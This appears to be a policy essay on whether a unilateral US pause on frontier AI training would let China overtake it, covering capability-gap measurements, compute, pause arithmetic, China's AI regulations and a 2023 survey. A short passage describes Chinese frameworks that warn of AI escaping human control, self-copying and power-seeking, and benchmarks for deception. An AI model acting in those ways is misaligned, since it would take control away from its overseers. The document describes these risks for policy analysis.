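In spring 2023, the letter's organizers and its critics disagreed about whether China could catch up in six months, but neither side offered a measurement. Specialists in Chinese AI, including Jeffrey Ding and Helen Toner, argued that year that Americans overrated China's ability. In 2026, the German broadcaster DW said China had once been "up to five years behind".

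Tests confirm that China was behind, but by far less than five years. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to December 2025, the top model on the index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Most Americans first noticed how small the gap was in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had released the first such models only four months earlier, and R1 scored above one of them, o1-mini, on Epoch's index. American technology shares lost $1 trillion, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), which counts three leading AI companies in the United States and dozens of strong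 ones in China. *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) also describes several organizations in each country as competing near the frontier.

### Measuring the gap in months

Evaluators measure the gap in months by finding when American models reached the score that a Chinese model has just achieved. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch's index in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, seven and a half months earlier.

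The gap widens and narrows as each side releases models. Four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 scored about 145, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154, but then the Chinese developers caught up again. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so this lag approximates the national gap.

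Epoch AI also puts that gap at 8 index points and reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, so the four-month figure implies that the frontier has recently moved faster than its trend. Chinese developers would need about four months to reach a frontier that had stopped moving if they could sustain the faster pace, and about seven months at the older pace.

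The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. A model with ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, which is one half when the two are equal. CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

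On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. It would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on cyber tasks. Those results imply gaps of six and four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar gap on 70 narrow cyber tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through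 most of 2025, with a somewhat longer gap on long tasks.

A week after CAISI's report, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap had shrunk to "say 3-5 months", from a debated six to nine months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

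The cyber results were less impressive. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, well ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11, but the best American models averaged 28.5. Another test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

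Chinese developers may lose the ground they gained in July. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that their lag could grow to as much as nine months.

Other well-known figures give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". The American lead in March 2026 was 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence later found a gap of 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

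The percentage gap between two models' test scores is a poor measure of how far apart they are in time. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed GPT-5.2 by only 5 percent in December 2025, although it was more than seven months behind. The original GPT-4 trailed GPT-5.2 by just 17 percent, even though it was almost three years old by then and few people would call the two models nearly equal.

### Why the measurements disagree

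DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, whereas CAISI's put it level with one eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. V4 Pro scored nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on public science and mathematics questions (90 percent against 96 on one set and 97 against 100 on another). It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on a software test that CAISI had built and never published (44 percent against 78) and on a largely private set of abstract puzzles (46 against 79).

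A developer can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to publish. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in an American lead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure is the more credible of the two. The same caution applies to Kimi K3's benchmark results, which Moonshot published itself. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 of these benchmarks and finds that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

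Public tests also miss models that companies have not released. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one user put the gap at under two months, because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released in February. Another user replied that Anthropic was already using a much stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. This user estimated a gap of about six months, counting from when each model was finished. The six-month figure is more relevant to a pause on training, because American companies would keep the models they had already trained. However, if they released those models during the pause, the companies behind them would have something new to learn from.

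The gap in practical use differs from the gap in model quality. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong Chinese model of November 2025, had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1. But a country with slightly weaker models could get more out of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the competition into compute, models and applications, and considers China most likely to win in applications because of its strength in manufacturing and infrastructure. Scott Alexander writes there that Beijing plans to accept models one to two years behind and put them into robots, drones and factories faster than the Americans do. A pause on frontier training would not stop either country from using the models it already has, so it would neither create nor remove an American deficit in applications.

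### Compute

The American lead is much larger in compute than in models. Alexander put it at about ten to one in total computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The difference also appears in individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 about 7 × 10^25, roughly 16 times as much, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Epoch estimates that the original GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was far more capable. A pause that capped training compute at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed Kimi K2 Thinking to be trained.

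China makes AI chips, but not many. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work. But as Anthropic notes, executives at leading Chinese laboratories also name the shortage of compute as one of their main constraints.

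Three US administrations have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chinese developers have got around the limits by using stockpiled and smuggled chips and by renting chips in other countries. Alexander, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the United States to add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there was no smuggling, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington let China buy advanced chips openly, the United States could add only about twice as much.

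In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is powerful but not its newest, to approved customers in China. Alexander wrote about an earlier proposal, before this announcement, so his ratio of two indicates what very large sales could do and doesn't estimate the effect of the December decision. Still, if the ratio is roughly right, a government can lose far more of its compute lead through chip sales than through most of the safety rules that critics say help China.

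The policy tightened again on November 19, 2026, when a Commerce Department rule began requiring licenses before data centers outside China can give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. They also say that Z.ai has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The new rule could delay the release until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the computing limits and the distillation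 crackdown.

The companies formed these expectations in the first days of the rule, and may find other suppliers or ways around it. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says performs like models three to four times its size.

### The lead after a pause

The cost of a unilateral pause depends on how far ahead the leader is, how long it stops, and how fast the follower moves in the meantime:

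lead after the pause = gap − (length of the pause × follower's relative speed)

The gap and the pause are measured in months. At a relative speed of 1, the follower makes one month of normal frontier progress every month, and at a speed of one half, it takes two months to make the same progress. The gap stays constant when the follower's speed is 1, which has roughly been the case on average since 2023.

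With a seven-month gap, a six-month pause leaves a lead of one month if the follower continues at full speed, or four months at half speed. The table also covers gaps of four months, Epoch's figure for 2026, and eight months, which CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Negative numbers mean the follower has taken the lead.

| Gap at the start | Length of pause | Full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
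|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 months | 6 months | −2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 4 months | 24 months | −20 | −8 | −2 |
| 8 months | 24 months | −16 | −4 | 2 |

If China is seven months behind, which is the average gap, the organizers of the 2023 letter were right that six months was too short for it to catch up, but only by one month. If the gap is four months, China would take the lead before the pause ended, unless the pause also slowed it down. The letter's proposal would therefore be riskier for the American lead now than it was in 2023, even though Chinese developers have considerably less compute.

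A two-year pause erases the American lead in nearly every case. China catches up by the end of a pause if it keeps at least a certain fraction of its normal speed, equal to the gap divided by the length of the pause. For a four-month gap and a two-year pause, that fraction is one sixth, so Chinese progress would have to slow by more than 83 percent for any lead to survive. A larger starting lead would help a good deal, and Anthropic thinks the United States could build one of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. If China kept progressing at full speed, a two-year pause would erase even a 24-month lead, but if China slowed to half speed, 12 months of that lead would remain.

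The same arithmetic applies without a pause. If the new restrictions cut Chinese developers to half speed while Americans carry on, the gap grows by half a month every month. After ten months, it would have grown from four months to nine, the figure in Ahmed's warning.

The formula also applies only if nothing stops the follower. If both sides paused under a common ceiling and China respected it, the lead would fall to zero at worst.

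A country that lost its lead during a pause might regain it afterward. It could keep building data centers and doing research below the limit during the pause, and if it had ten times its rival's compute, it could train a much larger model soon after the pause ended. But it would have to finish that model before the rival's lead did lasting damage. Whether it had enough time would depend on whether, and how soon, AI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage.

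### What sets the follower's speed

Chinese developers have kept pace with a frontier that Americans were pushing forward. If the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would lose some of what has let them move so fast. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute to compete: inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Of these, only inventing better methods can put the laboratory ahead of its rivals.

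Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, gives followers the most help. In one experiment the article cites, DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of difficult science questions. A student model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Only about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for part of a tenfold shortage of compute, but probably not all of it.

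Lambert, however, believes that distillation accounts for at most a fairly small part of Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that better design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, Kimi K2, and Lambert traces one of those improvements to academic research from 2024. Z.ai's delay is evidence that distillation matters more, since better safeguards should not hold up a model that barely relies on it, but companies may differ in how much they use it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. That would fit Epoch's observation that distilled models can do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

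Copying methods takes longer than copying outputs. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, whose success had shown that the idea worked. A follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

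Comparing China's actual lag with the lag expected from compute alone gives a rough estimate of how much it gains from following. Alexander estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, and Anthropic gives the same range for the lead without loopholes or distillation. The measured gap is four to eight months. Distillation, copied methods, smuggled and rented chips, and any real Chinese advantage in efficiency must together account for the difference. Only distillation and copied methods depend on American progress, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

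A follower's advantages would not disappear as soon as a pause began. The 2023 letter would have let companies keep selling their existing models, and Chinese developers could have learned from these until they caught up and had no stronger models to copy. China would therefore probably keep gaining about a month of progress per month until it caught up, then slow down. Suppose it starts four months behind, catches up at that rate and then continues at a quarter of it. After two years it is five months ahead, compared with 20 months if it never slows. A short pause would erase most of the existing lead but let China build little of its own. The effect of a long pause depends on how well Chinese developers can advance the frontier by themselves.

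Chinese laboratories would keep their talent and domestic chips whatever the Americans did. Lambert, who visited Moonshot, was struck by the quality of its team. Many Chinese laboratories have also had fewer users to serve, which leaves a larger share of their compute for training. Epoch is more skeptical that they could lead. AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so a company with less compute can test fewer ideas. The American companies, which have more compute, developed the biggest advances, including reasoning models. They also pay researchers more, with junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic around twice those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

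Chips matter more the longer a pause lasts. Alexander says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Epoch thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years if neither side pauses, but is less sure after that. A pause of a few months would end long before Chinese factories could make much difference, but a pause of many years might give them enough time. China's own regulations, which the next section covers, could also slow its developers.

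AI itself could instead raise the follower's relative speed. Companies increasingly use their best models to do AI research, and Epoch expects this to become much more important within a few years. While both countries train new models, this gives an advantage to the country with the better models. But a follower that caught up during a pause would have models as good at research as the leader's and, unlike the leader, could use them to train stronger ones. Its relative speed could then rise above 1, which would make every positive number in the table too optimistic.

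### Why the cost of safety rules is a different figure

Alexander estimates that safety rules would reduce the United States' advantage by only 1 to 2 percent. The estimate covers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report the results and protect whistleblowers. Alexander supposes that a company's tests might cost $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that delay and complexity would raise the figure to about 1 percent. A later round of rules, requiring outside audits and ways to check where chips are, might add another 1 percent.

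On these figures, the rules would reduce the largest model an American developer could train from 10 times the size of China's best to 9.8 times. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the American lead would shrink by three to six days. Even if Alexander's estimate is ten times too low, the rules would shorten the lead by roughly one to two months. This is a strong reply to Mike Johnson's claim that regulating AI would let China overtake America, at least for regulation of this kind.

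Safety rules take a small share of the budget for a training run that still goes ahead, but a pause cancels or delays the run itself. The leader's extra chips cannot widen its lead in models while it is not allowed to use them for frontier training. If the follower continues at full speed, a six-month pause reduces the lead by six months, about 30 to 60 times as much as the rules would. Alexander does not claim otherwise. He discusses a pause separately, pointing out that most people who want one want China to join.

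## Do China's own rules hold back its AI developers?

On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Critics of the 2023 letter had first brought up China less than two weeks earlier. Under the draft, companies would have to submit their systems for a security assessment before offering them to the public, and the output would have to reflect "the core values of socialism". Shares in Baidu, Alibaba and SenseTime fell that day. The draft gave the letter's defenders a reply to the critics. Meyer described it as China "implementing its own self-limitations", five days after Schmidt had said that a pause would simply benefit China.

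Two law professors at Chinese universities, Abiri and Huang (2023), took the argument further. In *A Red Flag?*, they interpreted the final rules as a deliberate choice, made mainly for domestic political reasons, "to decelerate the development of generative AI within China". They thought this could halt a global race to the bottom and give other countries a "much-needed respite" in which to write their own rules.

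China's rules count against the objection only if they noticeably slow the training of frontier models, which is what a pause would stop. A rule that only delays a chatbot's launch still lets the developer train its next model.

### What the rules require

China has no single AI law. Since 2021, its regulators have issued rules for one technology at a time, and each new rule reuses tools from earlier ones.

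The first set of rules took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news and video apps. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the rules to the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 that algorithms had taken over choosing the news in ByteDance's apps. Providers must promote mainstream values, adjust lists of trending topics by hand, avoid excessive price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The rules also created the algorithm registry, a government database. Developers whose systems could sway public opinion must report there how they trained and deployed those systems, including which datasets they used, and must complete a security self-assessment.

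China's rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, audio and video) took effect in January 2023. Providers must register their algorithms, users must give their real names, and content that might mislead the public must carry a conspicuous label. Dedicated labeling rules followed. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence a Brave New World* (2025) covers them and draft rules on ethics review. Labeling rules apply to a model's output, so they have little effect on how a developer trains it.

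The generative AI measures, in force since August 15, 2023, matter most to companies that make large language models. Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* shows in detail that the final text is much milder than the April draft.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
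| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent it | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Providers must suspend or end their service | Providers may warn them or limit some functions |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |

The final text also limits the measures to services offered to the public in China. Of these, only those that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration before launch. Even so, Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, describes this as the world's first licensing requirement for generative AI services.

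China has had separate rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact, since July 15, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. Providers must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use, and intervene when a user seems likely to attempt suicide. They must also send a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

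In May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The guidelines are looser than the regulations, and much of the text consists of instructions to agencies and companies to study, explore or improve something. Under the guidelines, developers should separate decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission and decisions that an agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and may require registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, they will rely mostly on companies to assess themselves. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation.

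The guidelines are also meant to spread the technology. They support a government target of more than 70 percent uptake of agents and smart devices by 2027, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarizes a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

### How a model gets approved

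*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes how a company must register and test a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. The company asks its model thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, from subversion of state power to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". The company must also screen the training data in a similar way. Regulators review the results before the model can go on sale.

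At first, some companies waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses of AI. Approval became easier as officials gained experience. When regulators began questioning companies in 2022, they barely knew how the algorithms worked. Sheehan judges that years of designing tests and reading results have made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

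A wait of several months for approval holds back capability much less than the six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested, because the developer can use the same chips to train a stronger model while it waits. The developer loses sales and user feedback in the meantime, which may eventually leave it with less money for training.

The known fines are small. Under the companion rules, a provider can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for refusing to correct a violation, and up to twice that for a violation that harms someone's life or health. Regulators have much more power over companies because they control access to the market. In 2023, shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, they ordered Apple to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. By February of that year, they had also told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms,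 which spared Chinese developers a strong American competitor.

### Companies push back

Chinese companies have had considerable influence over these rules. Tencent popularized the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. According to Zhang, the first draft of China's e-commerce law contained eight detailed provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after heavy lobbying from technology companies. A security standard for generative AI lost a planned blacklist of data sources between drafts.

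In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, Jeffrey Ding uses such cases to answer people who doubt that Chinese companies can resist their government at all. He writes that for a compliance manager at a Chinese company, "pushing back against the government is just part of the job". He also cites reports that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customer loan data for a national credit-scoring scheme.

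The companion rules changed in a similar way. The December 2025 draft would have required separate consent before providers trained models on users' conversations. Companies could previously use them by default if users could opt out within four clicks. Chen He, a data compliance manager whose commentary Ding translated, expected AI companies to object collectively. The final rule requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information in those conversations. Regulators also dropped a requirement that a human take over in emergencies and narrowed the definition of a companion to exclude tutoring bots and work assistants, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

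However, the final companion rules protect children more strongly than the draft did, including by banning virtual partners for minors. Ding predicted that regulators would weaken the requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values", but the final text still requires data to comply with those values. In these cases, Beijing relaxed requirements that would have been expensive for companies to meet, but did not relax those on political content and children.

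A pause would burden Chinese developers far more than a consent form would, so they would have strong reasons to lobby against it or for a very high threshold. Beijing could overrule them, but the record gives little reason to assume it would do so automatically.

### Training, internal use and compute

None of these rules limits how much compute a developer may use or how capable its models may become. The generative AI measures exempt organizations that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. Latham & Watkins thinks internal use and research probably fall outside the companion rules too. A Chinese company can therefore train the largest model its chips allow and use it for its own AI research without passing the 90 percent test.

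The reply to Schmidt has a serious weakness, because China's approval process begins only when a developer wants to sell something to the public. People who fear a decisive strategic advantage worry most about a developer that uses powerful models internally to build even better ones, and the process does not cover that use. Aguirre was right in 2023 that the process shows a government can slow the release of AI, but the letter had asked for a halt to training.

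The rules do affect training in minor ways. A developer planning a public release has to screen its data, which takes time and probably removes some useful material. The developer may also have to train the model further to answer political questions acceptably.

A more important exception is a set of ethics review measures that ten government bodies issued in spring 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the text. The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks in areas such as public order, health or human dignity. Before such a project starts, the person in charge must apply to an ethics committee, describing the algorithms, data sources, funding, expected uses and emergency plans. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It then reviews approved projects, generally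 at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

On paper, a committee could use these powers to stop a training run before it began. But most large developers will have their own committees to review their projects. The measures require companies to ensure that these committees can work independently, but members would need unusual courage to block their employer's most important product. Applications do not have to state how much compute a project will use, and the measures set no limit on the size of a training run.

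Projects on a special list also need a second review by government-selected experts. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for dangerous settings, systems that combine humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behavior or health, and models that can influence public opinion. Many large language models could fall into the last group. But the measures allow exemptions from the second review where another rule already requires registration or approval and takes ethics into account, so a chatbot intended for public release may well avoid it.

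The list is still relevant to a pause because the responsible ministries can change it. If Beijing decided to take part in a pause, it could add training runs above an agreed amount of compute to the list. It would then have a domestic procedure for reviewing those runs in advance and stopping them, without waiting for a new national law.

It is harder to infer from the rules whether China would want to honor a pause. They do show that Beijing will burden its own companies even while they trail their American rivals, and without asking Washington to do the same. Zhang gives a more drastic example from outside AI. On November 3, 2020, one day after Chinese regulators published draft rules on small loans, they suspended the stock market debut of the financial technology company Ant Group. The crackdown soon spread to e-commerce, ride-hailing and private tutoring. This is evidence that the Chinese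 government is able and willing to restrain its technology companies.

In both cases, though, the government was protecting its own authority, first over information and then over powerful companies, and that benefit didn't depend on what other countries did. Under a pause on frontier training, it would give up technological progress in return for protection from a danger it might consider remote, and that protection would depend partly on American compliance. Beijing also eased its crackdown when the economy weakened, which suggests it may not maintain restrictions that hurt growth. China's record on international promises is better evidence of how it would behave under a treaty than its treatment of chatbot companies is.

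The rules therefore weaken a broad version of the first premise, that China would never accept any restraint on its AI industry, but they do little to show that Chinese developers would stop frontier training if American developers did.

### Did the rules slow China down?

In May 2026, President Trump canceled the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. In June he signed a slimmer version, which set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, responded that China had had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years, during which its developers had largely caught up.

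Sheehan attributes this mainly to China's many top researchers and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba. He does not think regulation caused it, and argues that these strengths matter far more than policy. But he also credits an approach Chinese officials call "small, fast, flexible", in which regulators issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often and leave the details to technical standards that companies help write.

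China's history alone cannot show how fast it would have advanced under other rules. It might have caught up sooner without the early delays, and some of the companies that abandoned generative AI might have become strong competitors. Still, Sheehan's example is good evidence against the claim that a country that regulates AI necessarily loses the race, especially since the American proposals he discusses are much lighter than the Chinese rules.

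The same example counts against Meyer's original reply. In 2023, Meyer found it hard to see how the draft rules would not seriously hold back big Chinese companies, and Abiri and Huang expected the final measures to slow development. If Chinese developers then closed most of the gap under those rules, the slowdown was either short or small. Supporters of a pause can argue that China is already restraining itself, or that a country can regulate heavily and still keep up, but each argument weakens the other.

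Zhang explains the missing slowdown by arguing that the Chinese government never meant to impose much of one. In an early 2024 article, she argues that the generative AI measures and several local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". The measures mostly repeat existing duties and leave difficult questions, such as when training on someone else's work infringes copyright, to later decisions.

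Zhang argues that the main effect of China's AI rules is to signal what the leadership wants. Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion in enforcing them, so they look for such signals. When a strict draft becomes a lenient final text, officials and investors learn that the priority is growth. The Chinese state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to restrict them severely. Zhang thinks this leniency could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents that regulators are not ready for.

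Sheehan calls the rules burdensome and Zhang calls them lenient, but they are largely describing different things. Testing a model's answers to thousands of political questions is a burden, even if it does little to protect anyone from a dangerous system. Zhang also wrote before the ethics measures and the companion rules existed. The companion rules' protections for children are hard to dismiss as a signal to investors, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the draft of those rules a significant expansion beyond content control toward a broader range of social risks. But most of China's binding law is still lenient, as Zhang described, on the catastrophic risks that motivate proposals for a pause.

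Legal requirements may matter more in China than elsewhere. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of regulatory compliance rather than a research priority of their own. If so, few of them would do much about catastrophic risks until Beijing told them to. One exception is Z.ai, which delayed the open-weight release of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

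### Rules on loss of control

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control since at least September 2024, mostly in documents without legal force. A national safety framework released that month under the CAC's guidance said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A later commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to protect human survival.

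The 2023 letter's supporters worry about these same dangers, so Chinese officials have at least considered them. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework "is not a binding regulatory document", though it may show which technical standards and regulations will come next. A third version appeared in September 2026, shortly before Xi and Trump met, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

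In February 2026, a research institute under China's industry ministry added tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A Chinese standards body later published a 90-page report on AI agents, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but the report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The May guidelines on agents list "loss of operational control" among several security risks, but catastrophic risk is not their main focus, according to Geopolitechs. Many Chinese experts think that catastrophic scenarios assume an agent has unlimited resources and permissions, and that in practice people could cut off its compute, credit or access.

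Binding law has moved more slowly. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, it added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that American leaders would take Chinese warnings more seriously if Beijing passed a law at least as strong as SB 53, California's AI safety law. Such a law would not be a pause, but it would give Chinese companies duties concerning the relevant dangers, which the 90 percent test does not.

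Broader legislation may be coming. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted general AI laws, though two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the time was not right for such a law. In August, a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into such legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a November summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes planned safety standards that would cover development as well as use, and legislation that would cover data, algorithms and computing power. Rules on computing power could limit training runs, but they could just as easily support building more data centers. The reports included no draft text or timetable.

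## What have Chinese officials and scientists said about slowing down?

China's foreign ministry was asked in September 2026, after Amodei's essay, whether China would slow down. Some people in China had answered that question much earlier, in a survey researchers ran in the days after the open letter appeared.

### A survey of Chinese views on the 2023 letter

Yi Zeng, who had signed the letter, and three colleagues posted an anonymous online questionnaire about it. The main question was whether people supported the pause. By April 4, 2023, 566 people from most of China's provinces had responded, according to the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

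| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% |
| Support a six-month pause on all research into large models | 5.7% |
| Do not support a pause | 30.6% |
| Do not believe a pause would be effective | 29.5% |

The published shares leave about 7 percent of respondents unaccounted for. Counting both kinds of pause together, 33 percent of respondents supported a pause and 31 percent opposed one. Opposition was higher among people who worked on large models, at nearly 46 percent.

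Respondents agreed much more about regulation. About 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society, including 83 percent of those who opposed the pause. Most also expected large models to benefit them and society.

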